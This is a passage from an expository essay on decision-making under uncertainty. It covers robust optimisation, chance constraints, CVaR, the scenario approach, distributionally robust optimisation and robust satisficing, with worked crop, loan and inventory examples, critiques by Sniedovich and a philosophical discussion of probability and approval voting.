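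The exam tests repeatability on a fixed list of questions, a much weaker requirement than an acceptable worst case. It has no equivalent of the contractors in Redwood's experiment, so no one searches for the wording or picture that each model handles worst. Even if the 136 families were a random sample of such tasks and a model passed them all, it could still fail on about 2% of similar families.

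## Guarantees that cover fewer circumstances

The farmer who needs 50 a year has no acceptable crop if the guarantee has to cover floods. If it can exclude them, crops A and B both qualify, with worst cases of 90 and 55. Leaving a circumstance out of the uncertainty set can make an impossible task possible, but it doesn't make that circumstance less likely. Engineers and economists have developed several ways of choosing what to leave out, some of which also limit the damage when an excluded circumstance occurs.

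### Limiting how many things go wrong at once

Soyster (1973), in *Convex Programming with Set-Inclusive Constraints and Applications to Inexact Linear Programming*, proposed an early form of robust optimisation, in which a plan must work even if every uncertain number takes its worst value at once. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, write that researchers neglected the idea for a long time before returning to it in the late 1990s.

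Suppose a buyer orders 100 items that normally cost 10 each, but each price may be anything from 8 to 12. If every price rises to 12, the order costs 1,200, so a buyer who has only 1,100 can't guarantee payment.

In *The Price of Robustness* (2004), Bertsimas and Sim relaxed Soyster's model by assuming, as they did for delayed roads, that at most Γ (gamma) of the uncertain numbers reach their worst values. If 30 prices rise to 12 and the rest stay at 10, the order costs 1,060. The same limit also allows many small rises, such as 0.6 in every price.

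More than 30 prices may rise, but others will probably fall. Suppose the prices vary independently, and each is as likely to be a given amount above 10 as the same amount below it. For n items, the chance that the order exceeds its budget is then at most

exp(−Γ²/2n)

| Rises covered (Γ) | Budget | Chance of exceeding it is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,020 | 61% |
| 20 | 1,040 | 14% |
| 30 | 1,060 | 1.1% |
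| 50 | 1,100 | 0.0004% |
| 100 | 1,200 | 0 |

The buyer with 1,100 can't cover every case but can cover 50 price rises, which limits the risk of overspending to about 4 in a million. This bound holds for any symmetric distribution, so it usually overstates the risk. If each price is either 8 or 12 with equal probability, the true chance of exceeding 1,060 is about 0.09%.

Protection costs less relative to the size of the order as the order grows, because the Γ needed for a given bound is proportional to the square root of n. An order of 10,000 items needs Γ = 300 for the same 1.1% bound, and the reserve falls from 6% of the normal cost to 0.6%. Small orders benefit much less. With four items, each costing 8 or 12 with equal probability, all four cost 12 one time in 16, so only full protection keeps the risk within 1%.

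Bertsimas and Sim tested their method on a packing problem with 200 items. The aim is to choose the most valuable load within a weight limit, when each item's weight may differ from its estimate by up to 10%. Ignoring the uncertainty gives a load worth 5,592. Full protection reduces this by 5.5%, to 5,283. Setting Γ to about 37 reduces the value by only 1.54%, to about 5,506, and the chance of exceeding the weight limit is at most 0.57%. Someone who needs a load worth 5,500 could accept this plan but not the fully protected one.

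The probabilities depend heavily on the prices rising independently of one another. If a shortage pushes all 100 prices up to 12 in one order out of twenty, a budget of 1,060 fails at least 5% of the time, and the buyer is then short by 140. The plan still covers every case with at most 30 rises, but the 1.1% figure no longer applies.

### Using what is known about the uncertainties

Uncertain numbers are often linked, and an uncertainty set that ignores the links includes combinations that can't happen. *The Benefit of Uncertainty Coupling in Robust and Adaptive Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Na and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two stores. Each may need up to one unit of a product, and delivering a unit costs 300. Covering every combination takes two units and costs 600. But if the second store always needs at least half a unit more than the first, the first never needs more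 than half a unit, and the worst case costs 450.

Not every link between the stores' demands lowers the cost. Suppose instead that the two stores together never need more than 1.5 units. A supplier who has to fix both deliveries in advance must still send a full unit to each, because either store might need that much. The cost drops to 450 only if the supplier can hold 1.5 units and decide where to send them after learning the demand.

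Removing combinations of circumstances loses no protection if they really are impossible. Difficult circumstances that can happen can instead be covered by a weaker requirement. Bertsimas and colleagues mention a method by Aharon Ben-Tal and others that uses two uncertainty sets, a normal range of circumstances in which a plan must meet its limits fully and a wider range in which it may miss them by a limited amount. If the farmer's landlord accepts 30 less in a flood year, crop B becomes acceptable, because it pays at least 50 in ordinary and dry years and 20 in a flood. Crop A remains unacceptable because its loss of 200 far exceeds the allowance.

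### Allowing a small chance of failure

A chance constraint requires a decision to reach the threshold with at least a stated probability. For a permitted failure rate ε, the condition is

P( f(θ, x) ≥ τ ) ≥ 1 − ε

If the threshold is 50 and the allowed failure rate is 1%, crops A and B both pass, because each pays at least 50 with probability 0.99.

One can express the same test as a quantile, the highest payoff that a decision reaches with the required probability. The 99% quantile is 90 for crop A, 55 for crop B and 30 for crop C, and a crop meets the chance constraint exactly when its quantile is at least 50. In the 2021 exchange, Dalrymple placed quantiles somewhere between the average and the worst case. He noted that engineers who keep websites running routinely measure them as percentile latency, while theoretical computer scientists have largely neglected them. If 99% of a website's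 responses take at most 0.3 seconds, its 99th-percentile latency is no more than 0.3 seconds. But a page that needs 100 independent responses will have at least one that takes longer than 0.3 seconds about 63% of the time.

Dalrymple's description fits crop A, whose 99% quantile of 90 lies between its worst case of −200 and its average of 96.1. In general, a quantile is never below the worst case, but it can be far above the average. If crop A lost 20,000 in a flood instead of 200, its average would be about −102 and its 99% quantile would still be 90. A decision can therefore satisfy a chance constraint and be unacceptable on average, which is impossible for a decision that is acceptable in the worst case.

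A chance constraint limits how often a decision fails but not how badly. Crops A and B are equally likely to reach 50, but when they fall short, the outcome is −200 for A and 20 for B. Abraham Charnes and William Cooper introduced the P-model in 1963, and Jaillet, Jena and colleagues, in *Satisficing Models under Uncertainty*, credit it with bringing Simon's idea into mathematical optimisation. The P-model selects the decision most likely to meet its requirements, so it can't choose between A and B either.

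Calculating the probability that a decision meets a requirement can be hard, as with the delivery firm's orders, and finding a good decision is harder still. Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2019) explain that chance constraints are usually non-convex even when the problem is convex in each separate circumstance. This means that a blend of two decisions that each satisfy a chance constraint can violate it.

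For example, a lender can put all its money into one of two loans or split it equally between them. With all the money in one loan, the lender earns 2 if the borrower repays and loses 100 if not. Each borrower independently has a 0.8% chance of default, and the lender requires at least a 99% chance of losing no more than 10. Putting all the money into either loan meets this requirement, because the chance of a large loss is only 0.8%. Splitting it does not, because the chance that at least one borrower defaults is about 1.6%, and a single default still costs 49. The requirement rules out the split, even though most lenders would consider it safer.

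### The average of the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean payoff over the worst fraction ε of cases, fixes both faults by accounting for the size of the losses. For crop A, the worst 5% of cases consist of 1% flood and 4% dry years, so the CVaR is (1 × −200 + 4 × 90)/5 = 32.

| Crop | All cases | Worst 10% | Worst 5% | Worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96.1 | 61 | 32 | −200 |
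| B | 59.15 | 51.5 | 48 | 20 |
| C | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Taking the whole distribution gives the average, and a small enough fraction gives the worst case. As the fraction shrinks, the best crop changes from A to B to C. With a threshold of 50, A and B are acceptable at 10%, but no crop is acceptable at 5% or below.

Unlike a quantile, CVaR always lies between the worst case and the average. It is never higher than the quantile for the same fraction, because it averages outcomes at or below that quantile. A decision with an acceptable CVaR is therefore acceptable on average and satisfies the chance constraint.

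For the two loans, the worst 1% of outcomes average about −80 if all the money is in one loan and about −49 if the lender splits it. Splitting the money is therefore safer by CVaR, which matches common sense.

The measure is also much easier to optimise. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, proved a formula that, rewritten for payoffs, is

CVaR = the highest value, over all numbers t, of t − E[max(t − f(θ, x), 0)]/ε

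For crop A at 10%, the best t is 90. Only floods give a payoff below that. They fall short by 290 and have probability 0.01, so the formula gives 90 − 2.9/0.1 = 61. The calculation can search over t and θ together, so there is no need to find the quantile first. If the payoff is concave, meaning that a blend of two decisions has a payoff at least as high as the same blend of their payoffs, any local maximum is also a global maximum. If the payoffs are weighted sums and the sample of circumstances is finite, the problem becomes a linear program.

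Rockafellar and Uryasev also showed that minimising the variance, the quantile of losses or the CVaR leads to the same portfolio if losses follow a normal distribution and the investor's required return is a binding limit. The measures lead to different portfolios when rare losses are larger than a normal distribution would suggest. The original proof assumed that losses vary continuously, and *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* extended the theory to finite lists of outcomes, such as the farmer's three kinds of year.

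Bank regulators have made the same change. Earlier rules based the capital that banks hold against trading losses on value at risk, a quantile of losses. The Financial Stability Institute's summary *Revised market risk framework* (2017) describes weaknesses in those rules that left trading positions seriously undercapitalised before the 2008 crisis. The Basel Committee (2016), which sets international standards for bank supervision, replaced value at risk with expected shortfall, another name for CVaR, to take better account of extreme losses. Its *The market risk framework* (2019) estimates that the revised rules raise capital requirements for market risk by 22% on average, but that figure includes the effects of many other changes.

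An option with a good CVaR can still have unacceptable individual outcomes. Crop A passes at 10%, with a CVaR of 61, even though it loses 200 in a flood, because the worst tenth also includes dry years that outweigh the flood loss in the average. Choosing a smaller fraction gives more protection but leaves less data for estimating the CVaR, since the worst 1% of 1,000 trading days is only ten days.

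### Designing from a random sample

The scenario approach obtains a chance constraint without calculating any probabilities. An engineer draws N circumstances at random and finds the best design that meets the requirements in all of them. Since N is finite, this is an ordinary optimisation problem, even if the full uncertainty set is infinite.

Suppose a town builds a flood wall as high as the highest of the last 99 floods. If all floods are independent draws from the same source, the next is equally likely to take any rank among the hundred, so it has a 1% chance of overtopping the wall. The same argument extends to a convex problem with d numbers to choose and N sampled circumstances. At most d of those circumstances determine the solution, and removing any one of the others leaves it unchanged. A new circumstance makes the design fail only if it would be among the d or fewer that determine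 the solution for all N + 1, so the average probability of failure is at most d/(N + 1).

This is an average over possible samples, and an unlucky sample can produce a worse design. Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, give a guarantee that deals with bad luck separately. Let ε be the permitted probability of failure and β the permitted chance of drawing a misleading sample. It is enough to take

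N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d)

With 10 variables, a failure rate of 1% and a β of one in a million, this comes to 4,764 circumstances. A design fixed beforehand would need only about 1,375 random trials without a failure for the same assurance. The engineer needs more samples here because fitting the design to the data makes good results on that data less informative. *Scenario optimization with certificates and applications to anti-windup design* (2014) gives a sharper formula that reduces the 4,764 to about 3,610.

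Increasing coverage takes a much larger sample than increasing confidence. Reducing β to one in a trillion raises the required sample size from 4,764 to about 7,500, while reducing the failure rate to 0.1% raises it to about 47,600. A failure rate of zero would require an infinite sample, so the method can't provide a true worst-case guarantee.

Campi and colleagues applied it to a device that cancels random disturbances in a system with four uncertain parameters. From 5,206 randomly drawn versions of the system, they computed a design whose error variance is at most 1.16 in all but 1% of versions. There is a one in ten billion chance that the sample was unrepresentative enough to make this guarantee false. A device tuned to the expected parameters cancels the disturbance completely when those parameters are correct, but its error variance exceeds 1.16 for some other versions.

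Solving the sampled problem can also prove that a requirement is impossible to meet. A design that works in every circumstance must work in the 5,206 sampled ones, where the best achievable variance was 1.16. No device of this type can therefore provide a variance of 1.0 throughout the uncertainty set. If an engineer can accept 1.2, there is a design that is acceptable in at least 99% of versions.

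The meaning of the 99% depends on the distribution from which the samples are drawn. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) emphasises that the formula holds for any distribution, even an unknown one, which is valuable when the samples are real observations. In the device example, however, the researchers drew the parameters uniformly from a range they had chosen, so the 1% is a share of that range and may not be the share of real devices that fail. Campi and colleagues accept both uses, noting that the distribution sometimes expresses only how important each circumstance is to the designer.

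Carè, Campi and Garatti (2026) extend the method in *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties*, showing how to check a finished design against a stricter requirement without collecting new data. For example, an engineer might design a controller to be stable and then ask how often it is stable with a comfortable margin. The guarantee is stronger when fewer of the sampled circumstances either determine the design or make it miss the stricter requirement. The samples must still be independent and come from the same distribution as future circumstances.

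### Guarding against a wrong distribution

Averages, quantiles and CVaR all need a probability distribution, and an estimate of one may be wrong. Optimising makes the errors worse because it often selects an option whose average has been overestimated. Distributionally robust optimisation replaces the single distribution with an ambiguity set, a collection of distributions that might be the true one, and selects the decision with the best worst-case average across the set.

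Kuhn and colleagues trace the approach to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock to order when one knows only the mean and variance of demand. His ambiguity set contains every distribution with that mean and variance, and these can differ greatly. A coin toss that pays 1 or −1 has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. So does a gamble that pays nothing 99% of the time and otherwise pays 10 or −10 with equal probability. The set includes both, although anyone with plenty of data could tell them apart.

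Later researchers therefore started from an estimated distribution and covered every distribution within some distance of it. Suppose the farmer allows for up to a certain amount of probability to shift from one kind of year to another. The worst shift is from ordinary years to flood years. Each percentage point shifted this way lowers crop A's average payoff by 3 units and crop B's by only 0.4.

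| Probability that may shift | Crop A | Crop B | Crop C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1 | 59.15 | 30 |
| 5 points | 81.1 | 57.15 | 30 |
| 20 points | 36.1 | 51.15 | 30 |
| 30 points | 6.1 | 47.15 | 30 |

With a margin of 5 points, crops A and B both average at least 50 under every distribution in the set. With 20 points, only B does, and with 30, no crop does. A very large margin would include a distribution in which a flood is certain, and the task would again be the original worst-case problem. As data accumulate, the farmer can reduce the margin, and the task becomes closer to the ordinary average-case problem.

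CVaR is a special case of this approach. The mean of the worst 5% equals the lowest average across all distributions that make each circumstance at most 20 times as probable as estimated. The probability of a flood can therefore rise from 1% to 20%, and the worst such distribution for crop A makes all the other years dry. The crop's average is then 0.2 × −200 + 0.8 × 90 = 32, the same as before. So even someone who cares only about averages has a reason to look at CVaR, because it protects against underestimating the probability of bad circumstances.

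It gives no protection against circumstances that the estimate leaves out, since 20 times zero is zero. If fifty years of records contain no flood, reweighting those years can't produce one. Other measures of distance, such as the Wasserstein distance, allow outcomes to change as well as their probabilities. They measure each change by how much probability moves and how far. A set defined this way can include a drought slightly worse than any on record, but a disaster far outside the data is excluded or very improbable unless the set is large.

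Like CVaR, even a correct ambiguity set protects only an average, not the result in any one year.

### When the assumptions are wrong

All these guarantees fail if their assumptions are false, and the data used to build them may not show this. Suppose an engineer uses 4,764 hourly weather readings as the random sample for a design with ten variables. The readings cover less than seven months, so they may include no winter storms, and readings an hour apart are far from independent. The formula still gives a failure rate of 1%, but the true rate could be many times higher. Adding hourly readings from the same months would not reveal the problem.

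Robust optimisation doesn't need probabilities if it uses only the uncertainty set, but somebody still has to decide where the set ends. A builder who designs for winds of up to 150 km/h has no guarantee at 160. Extending the set to 200 provides one, but the client may not be able to afford any design that meets it. Someone who can't afford full protection has to judge which dangers to leave out, and can use mathematics to work out what each choice costs but not whether it is safe.

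Any guarantee with an exception is weakest against an opponent. A filter that stops 99% of randomly drawn attacks stops none if the attacker can find one that gets through and use it every time.

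## Fixing the target and widening the range of circumstances

A builder who designs for winds of up to 150 km/h chooses the uncertainty set first and has to accept whatever the best design achieves within it. The builder could instead start by requiring that the roof stay on, then choose the affordable design that keeps it on in the strongest wind. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, call this robust satisficing. Some decision will nearly always meet the target, because the set can be narrowed until one does, but nobody knows in advance how narrow it will have to be.

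### The largest tolerable disturbance

The Israeli engineer Yakov Ben-Haim built info-gap decision theory around this idea. It starts from an estimate of the circumstance and considers larger and larger sets around it. The robustness of a decision θ is

the largest r such that f(θ, x) ≥ τ for every x within distance r of the estimate

The theory recommends the decision with the greatest robustness. A decision that misses τ even when the estimate is exactly right has none.

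Suppose a farmer expects 60 cm of rain and can plant maize or millet. If the rainfall may differ from the estimate by up to r cm, maize will pay at least 100 − 4r and millet at least 70 − r. Maize pays more if the estimate is right, but its guaranteed payoff falls four times as fast as millet's as r increases.

| Threshold τ | Error maize can tolerate | Error millet can tolerate | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
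| 80 | 5 cm | none | Maize |
| 64 | 9 cm | 6 cm | Maize |
| 50 | 12.5 cm | 20 cm | Millet |
| 30 | 17.5 cm | 40 cm | Millet |

The two guarantees are equal at r = 10, where both crops return at least 60. A farmer who needs more than 60 should plant maize, and one who needs less should plant millet. The higher the farmer's threshold, the less error either crop can tolerate.

### Limiting the shortfall everywhere

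Info-gap robustness measures how far circumstances can move before the first miss, and ignores how bad things get after that. Long, Sim and Zhou (2021), in *Robust Satisficing*, proposed a model that limits the shortfall at every distance. In terms of payoffs, it looks for a decision θ and the smallest k ≥ 0 such that

E_P f(θ, x) ≥ τ − k Δ(P, P̂) for every distribution P

Here P̂ is the distribution estimated from data, E_P is the average under P, and Δ measures the distance between P and P̂. Long and colleagues stated the model in terms of costs, so the expected cost may exceed its target only in proportion to this distance. They call the smallest k for a decision its fragility. When the distance is zero, the model allows no shortfall, so τ can't be higher than the best average under P̂.

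The three crops from the first section show how this differs from info-gap robustness. Suppose the distance between two distributions is the number of percentage points of probability that have to move to turn one into the other, and the farmer needs an average of 55. Crop C averages 30, so it is ruled out.

| | Crop A | Crop B |
|---|---|---|
| Average under the estimate | 96.1 | 59.15 |
| Shift it can tolerate before averaging less than 55 | 13.7 points | 10.4 points |
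| Average if a flood is certain | −200 | 20 |
| Fragility (largest shortfall per point) | 2.58 | 0.35 |

Crop A tolerates the larger shift, so it ranks first under info-gap. But if the probabilities shift by 99 points, making a flood certain, crop A falls 255 short, or 2.58 per point. Crop B's shortfall never exceeds 0.35 per point, so B ranks first under the model of Long and colleagues. Which crop the farmer should choose depends on whether a large shortfall is worse for them than a small one.

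### Choosing a radius or a target

Distributionally robust optimisation guards against every distribution within a fixed distance of the estimate. It starts from the same data, but the user has to set a different number, which is that distance.

| Step | Fixed set | Robust satisficing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Estimate the distribution | Estimate the distribution |
| 2 | Choose a radius r | Choose a target τ |
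| 3 | Find each decision's lowest average within r | Find each decision's fragility k |
| 4 | Select the decision with the highest of these | Select the decision with the lowest k |
| Guarantee | The same average anywhere within r, and nothing beyond | At least τ − kΔ at any distance Δ |

Long and colleagues think that most people will find step 2 easier with a target. A manager can say "5% less than our best estimate", but few managers have a view about distances between distributions. There are formulas for a radius large enough to include the true distribution with high confidence, but their constants are hard to estimate. Analysts therefore usually try several radii on data they have set aside, but a year of weekly records gives them only 52 observations. Saday, Yıldırım and Tekin (2023), in *Robust Bayesian Satisficing*, give the example of people with type 1 diabetes, who choose an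 insulin dose after estimating the carbohydrate in a meal and often estimate badly. The range of plausible errors is hard to specify, but doctors already work with a safe range for blood glucose.

Steps 3 and 4 take about the same effort in both methods. If the distance is the Wasserstein distance and the possible circumstances form a convex set, the two optimisation problems have nearly the same form.

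The guarantees differ more. Long and colleagues illustrate this with a stock-ordering problem, though the numbers here are not theirs. Ten shops may each need up to 10 units of a product. A unit costs 1 if the company orders it in advance and 2 in an emergency. Suppose the company fixes an uncertainty set in which total demand is at most 40. In the worst case, all the demand falls in the four shops with the least stock, so most advance stock is wasted and the plan with the best worst case is to order nothing in advance. If the company instead sets a target cost of 20 and limits any cost above that in proportion to total demand, the best plan is to send 2 units to each shop in advance.

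| Demand | Cost of ordering nothing | Cost of 2 units per shop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 |
| 10 units in each of four shops | 80 | 84 |
| 4 units in each of ten shops | 80 | 60 |
| 10 units in each of ten shops | 200 | 180 |

The satisficing plan costs 4 more in the worst case that the fixed set covers, and 20 less when demand is far outside it.

### When the two methods choose the same decision

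Sim, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *The Analytics of Robust Satisficing*, proved that for a suitably chosen target, the satisficing solution is also the solution for a fixed set of a matching size. Kurtz and van Parys (2026), in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, proved that for an arbitrary target, a matching size exists for at least one satisficing solution if the problem meets three conditions. They describe satisficing models that meet these conditions as "nothing but robust formulations in disguise". First, any blend of permitted decisions must also be permitted. Second, a blend's payoff must be at least as high as the same blend of the individual decisions' payoffs. Third, the payoff must be convex in the circumstance, as any weighted sum of the uncertain numbers is.

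Their counterexample has only three decisions, and blending is not allowed. Rescaled to payoffs, the guarantees at distance r from the estimate are:

| Decision | Guaranteed payoff | At r = 0 | At r = 1 | At r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100 − 20r | 100 | 80 | 40 |
| Y | 90 − 10r | 90 | 80 | 60 |
| Z | 95 − 17.7r | 95 | 77.3 | 41.9 |

With a target of 95, decision Y misses the target even when the estimate is correct. For X to stay above 95 − kr at every distance r from the estimate, k must be at least 20. For Z, k can be as low as 17.7, so Z is the satisficing solution. But Z is not worst-case optimal for any size of set, because X has the best worst case at distances below 1 and Y has the best at distances above 1.

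If the chooser could blend decisions, half of X and half of Y would guarantee about 95 − 11.2r. This guarantee falls more slowly with distance r than the average of the guarantees for X and Y, because no single circumstance is worst for both. The blend is the new satisficing solution, and it also has the best worst case when r is about 0.75. So the disagreement came from the all-or-nothing choice, which also made the two-scenario road problem hard.

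Info-gap robustness can't produce such a disagreement if the guarantees change continuously with the distance r. Suppose the most robust decision guarantees at least τ up to a distance r. If another decision guaranteed more than τ at that distance, it would still guarantee τ slightly further out, and so would be more robust. In the example, info-gap selects X, which guarantees the target of 95 up to a distance of 0.25.

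The model of Long and colleagues can also have no solution, even when the target is modest. Kurtz and van Parys consider a depot whose customers' frustration grows with the square of their distance from it. If one customer in a million turns out to live 1,000 km away, the distribution shifts by about 0.001 but average frustration rises by about 1. At 10,000 km, the ratio of the rise to the shift is ten times as large. If customers can live arbitrarily far away, this ratio has no upper limit, so no k is large enough.

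### Statistical guarantees and experiments

Li, Xu and Zhan (2024), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing*, derived the model's guarantees when the data are a random sample. Suppose the lowest average cost on the data is 100 and the user accepts 105. With enough data, the true expected cost of the chosen decision is between about 100 and 105. With less data, the interval is wider at both ends by an amount proportional to the likely distance between the estimated and true distributions. The comparable result for a fixed set gives only an upper limit, and computing it requires solving a min-max problem. If future circumstances follow a different distribution from the sample, the interval widens further, in proportion to the difference.

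The interval can shrink very slowly. When ten quantities are uncertain, the bound Li and colleagues use requires about 1,000 times as much data to halve the distance between the estimated and true distributions. Sim and colleagues avoid this by using later results for fixed sets. They show that the target only needs to be below the best estimated payoff by an amount inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size.

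In the experiments by Li and colleagues, robust satisficing did better than minimising the average loss on the data, especially when samples were small or the distribution changed. It was also less sensitive to its setting than the fixed-set method. *Robust Conic Satisficing* (Ramachandra, Rujeerapaiboon and Sim, 2022) describes an earlier study of standard prediction problems in which robust satisficing generally beat robust optimisation, even though the researchers tuned both on held-out data. Sim co-authored both that study and the original model.

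Kurtz and van Parys, who were proposing a rival method, found a less clear advantage for satisficing. They tested several methods on a packing problem with 50 uncertain costs. On normally distributed data, satisficing came close to the best trade-off between average and worst-case cost, but the result depended heavily on the target. On data with rare, very large costs, satisficing had nearly the lowest worst-case cost, but its average cost was much higher than that of their own method, and its 90% quantile was higher than even that of a plan that ignored uncertainty.

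The same experiments exposed a weakness in fixed sets. The sets that gave the best results on new data were so small that they contained none of the test cases, because a random draw of 50 uncertain numbers is almost never close to the average in all of them at once. The decisions were good, but their formal guarantees didn't apply to any of these cases. A satisficing guarantee does apply to them, although it weakens with distance. For every set size, the rival method limits how far a decision's worst case falls below the best achievable one, and its guarantees were tighter across most of the test data.

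### Finding a robust design by experiment

So far the payoff has been a known function, but in many design problems the only way to learn a design's payoff is to build and test it. Bayesian optimisation addresses such problems by fitting a statistical model to past test results and using the model to choose the next test.

Kinnunen, Mikkola and colleagues (2026), in *Maximally Robust Satisficing Bayesian Optimization*, give the example of a cake recipe that professionals develop with accurate scales and ovens and people then follow at home with less accurate ones. The aim is to find the recipe that tolerates the largest errors and still tastes good enough, which is info-gap robustness with the errors as the circumstance. Their method concentrates its tests near the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable designs, because that boundary determines how much error a design can tolerate.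 It uses few tests to measure exactly how good the acceptable designs are.

In one two-dimensional example, the design with the highest payoff was near the corner of the design space, at (0.95, 0.95), but the most robust acceptable design was near the middle, at (0.51, 0.51). An ordinary optimiser found the first, which left little margin for error. Kinnunen and colleagues then compared four methods on five problems, each with a low and a high threshold. Their method did best or tied for best in seven of the ten cases. An earlier satisficing method by Saday's group did slightly better in the other three, although the researchers had helped it by supplying the true size of the largest tolerable error.

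When the threshold was close to the highest possible payoff, the ordinary optimiser was more efficient. Few designs met the threshold, and all were close to the best one, so looking for the best design was the quickest way to find them. Kinnunen and colleagues have not proved that their method always converges on the right design.

Saday and colleagues studied a learner who acts repeatedly while the distribution of circumstances keeps changing. No learner can be sure of reaching τ under every change, and even one who knew the payoff function exactly could count only on τ minus the fragility times the size of the change. Their algorithm's average shortfall per round from this weaker standard shrinks towards zero, however large the changes are, but the upper limit on its shortfall from τ grows with the total amount of change.

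### Robust satisficing as a standard of rationality

Simon described satisficing as something people do when they can't optimise. Schwartz and colleagues go further and argue that a rational person should use robust satisficing when probabilities have no clear meaning. They say that most decisions in life involve this ambiguity, and that someone who tries to maximise expected utility in such conditions may be deceiving themselves.

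The Ellsberg paradox gives the claim some support. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour they are given. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn can explain this preference, because red and black can't both be less likely than a half. Ben-Haim (2020), in *Lecture Notes on Robust-Satisficing Behavior*, analyses the paradox with info-gap theory. Suppose you want at least a 45% chance of winning. The first urn certainly gives you this, but the second does only if its share of your colour is no more than 5 percentage points below a half. The first urn is therefore the more robust bet for either colour.

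### Sniedovich's objections

Moshe Sniedovich, an operations researcher and longtime critic of info-gap theory, reviewed the paper by Schwartz and colleagues in his *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010). One of his objections is that the theory is not new, because it is an instance of Wald's rule. The theory can be put in Wald's form by treating a decision θ and a distance r as a single choice. The payoff is −1 in any circumstance within distance r where θ misses τ, and r in every other circumstance. The worst case of the pair is therefore r if θ reaches τ in every circumstance within distance r, and −1 if it doesn't. Choosing the pair with the best worst case is the same as choosing the most robust decision.

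The mathematics is correct, and the usual reply is that the user still has to supply different inputs to each method. Wald's rule needs a fixed set of circumstances and ignores what the user can accept, which is why it selected crop C for a farmer who needed 50. Info-gap would reject crop C at the start, because it never pays 50. So the objection refutes the claim that info-gap is an alternative to worst-case reasoning, but it doesn't make info-gap less useful.

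Sniedovich's more serious objection is that info-gap explores only the neighbourhood of the estimate, yet its advocates recommend it for severe uncertainty, when the estimate may be little better than a guess. Suppose the farmer who expects 60 cm of rain can choose between two more crops. One pays 50 at any rainfall up to 200 cm, except between 65 and 66 cm, when a pest thrives. The other pays 50 only between 54 and 66 cm. The first can tolerate an error of 5 cm and the second an error of 6 cm, so info-gap selects the second. If the estimate is unreliable, this is a terrible choice, because the first crop succeeds over a much wider range of rainfall. Info-gap therefore doesn't always find the option that succeeds in the "widest set of circumstances", as Schwartz and colleagues put it.

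A possible reply comes from theorems in Ben-Haim's lecture slides *Paradox of Choice* (2018), under which robustness is a proxy for the probability of survival. The maize and millet example shows how such a theorem can work. Suppose that, at a threshold of 50, maize succeeds exactly when the error is at most 12.5 cm, and millet exactly when it is at most 20 cm. Any rainfall that is good enough for maize is then good enough for millet, so millet is at least as likely to succeed under any probability distribution, and the farmer doesn't need to know which distribution is correct. The reply fails for the two extra crops, because each succeeds in some range of rainfall where the other fails. To choose between them, the farmer needs some idea of how likely each range is.

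### Whether robustness hides a probability

*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) raises a related worry about a different version of robust satisficing, the one used in Robust Decision Making. Robert Lempert and colleagues developed this method at the American research organisation RAND. Analysts simulate each policy in many possible futures and look for one that does reasonably well in most of them. A 2000 study of climate policy, for example, compared a carbon tax, a technology subsidy and a combination of the two across 1,611 sets of assumptions.

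To say that one policy is acceptable in more futures than another, you have to decide how to count futures. Giving each future equal weight looks like giving it equal probability, but the method is meant for cases where nobody can assign probabilities. Counting probability distributions instead of futures doesn't obviously help. If you give half your confidence to a 1% chance of flood and half to a 9% chance, you are in effect treating the chance as 5%, and you could then maximise the average.

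Mogensen and Thorstad suggest the reply that weights over a list are probabilities only if exactly one item on the list is the true one. Some philosophers hold that when evidence is poor, we should have an imprecise state of mind, represented by a whole set of distributions together. No member of the set is then the correct distribution, so weights over its members are not probabilities of being correct. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how many people this will convince. Lempert and his colleagues often describe the probabilities as unknown, which suggests that a correct distribution exists. The reply also fails if the weights apply to futures themselves, since exactly one future will happen.

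Info-gap theory measures distance instead of counting circumstances, but this can have a similar effect. If one crop is sensitive to rainfall and another to market prices, which one tolerates the larger disturbance depends on how many centimetres of rain are treated as equal to a 10% fall in price. A farmer would probably choose that number by considering which of the two disturbances is more likely.

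### Why good enough and not best

Mogensen and Thorstad also ask why a robust choice should be a satisficing one. In the 1960s Martin Starr proposed choosing the option that is best under the largest share of probability distributions, a robust criterion that needs no threshold. Simon's reason for satisficing, that it saves the effort of searching, doesn't apply when all the options are already known.

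Their answer comes from voting theory, with each probability distribution treated as a voter. Starr's rule is an ordinary election in which each voter names a favourite, while robust satisficing is approval voting, in which each voter supports every acceptable candidate. Suppose 60% of the voters prefer a climate policy that combines a tax with a subsidy, and 40% prefer a tax alone. In an ordinary election, the combined policy wins. But if someone offers two versions of it, with a larger and a smaller subsidy, its supporters may split 30% each, and the tax alone wins with 40%. Under approval voting, most people who accept one version will accept the other, so offering both versions does no harm. This matters for policy analysis because an analyst can divide almost any policy into as many versions as they like.

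The argument works only if the threshold is fixed. Robust Decision Making usually defines an acceptable result as one with low regret, so adding an option can make an existing one unacceptable. Lempert and colleagues defend regret on the grounds that decision-makers don't want to look foolish afterwards. Mogensen and Thorstad think protection against vote-splitting matters much more, and that regret is a poor measure of catastrophe. If runaway warming made the Earth uninhabitable and no policy could have prevented it, the outcome would be a catastrophe even though every policy would have zero regret.

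They admit that this defence is incomplete. Approval voting may be better than naming a favourite, but some voting methods that use no threshold may be better still.
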